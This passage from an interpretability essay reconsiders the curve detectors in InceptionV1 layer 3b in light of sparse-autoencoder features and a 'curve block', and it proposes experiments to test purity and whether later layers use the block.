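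A better way to decide would be to measure how much of the loop lies outside the ten units. If nearly all of it lay along their axes, the block would be essentially the same family of units under a new name. Gorton's figures suggest that a fair amount lies elsewhere, since every feature had at least a fifth of its positive weight outside the 5×5 branch. In that case, the original account was right about the ten units but incomplete about how the layer represents curves.

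### What changes in the six claims

The claims about reliability, causality and generality still hold, because they concern how a unit responds to images, and describing the rest of the layer doesn't change those measurements. If 3b:379 responds strongly almost only to curves in one orientation, that remains true even if its response is described as one coordinate of a loop.

The claim about the family of curve detectors changes most. The revised claim would be that the layer as a whole covers all orientations, with the ten units in the family carrying much of the signal and other units supplying the rest.

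Whether a direction is pure and whether a unit is pure are separate questions. A direction can be pure even if the units that contribute to it are mixed, as the single-curve features from 3b:359 suggest. A unit that looks pure may have a small weight in several unrelated features, which could explain why some patches without curves weakly excite 3b:379. One could check by listing every SAE feature with a substantial weight on that unit and finding which are active on those patches. The block needs its own purity test, because the orientation experiment used only drawings of curves and so doesn't show how often the block is active on photographs without curves.

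The claim about use is the least settled, because later layers may also get information about arcs from units outside the ten. Fel and colleagues describe all their analyses before their experiment on SDXL, including the one of InceptionV1, as "purely statistical". In SDXL, a network that generates images, they could change the shape of a pretzel in the picture by setting the values of a block that was active for pretzels. They report no such experiment on the curve block.

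One could test whether later layers use the block as a record of orientation by showing the network an arc at orientation t and replacing the block's contribution m(t) with m(t + 90°), leaving the other activations unchanged. If they do, units in 4a should respond as though the arc had turned by 90 degrees. An equally large change in a random 16-dimensional subspace should not have this effect. Repeating the replacement for the ten units alone, and then for everything in the block except those units, would show which part the later layers depend on.
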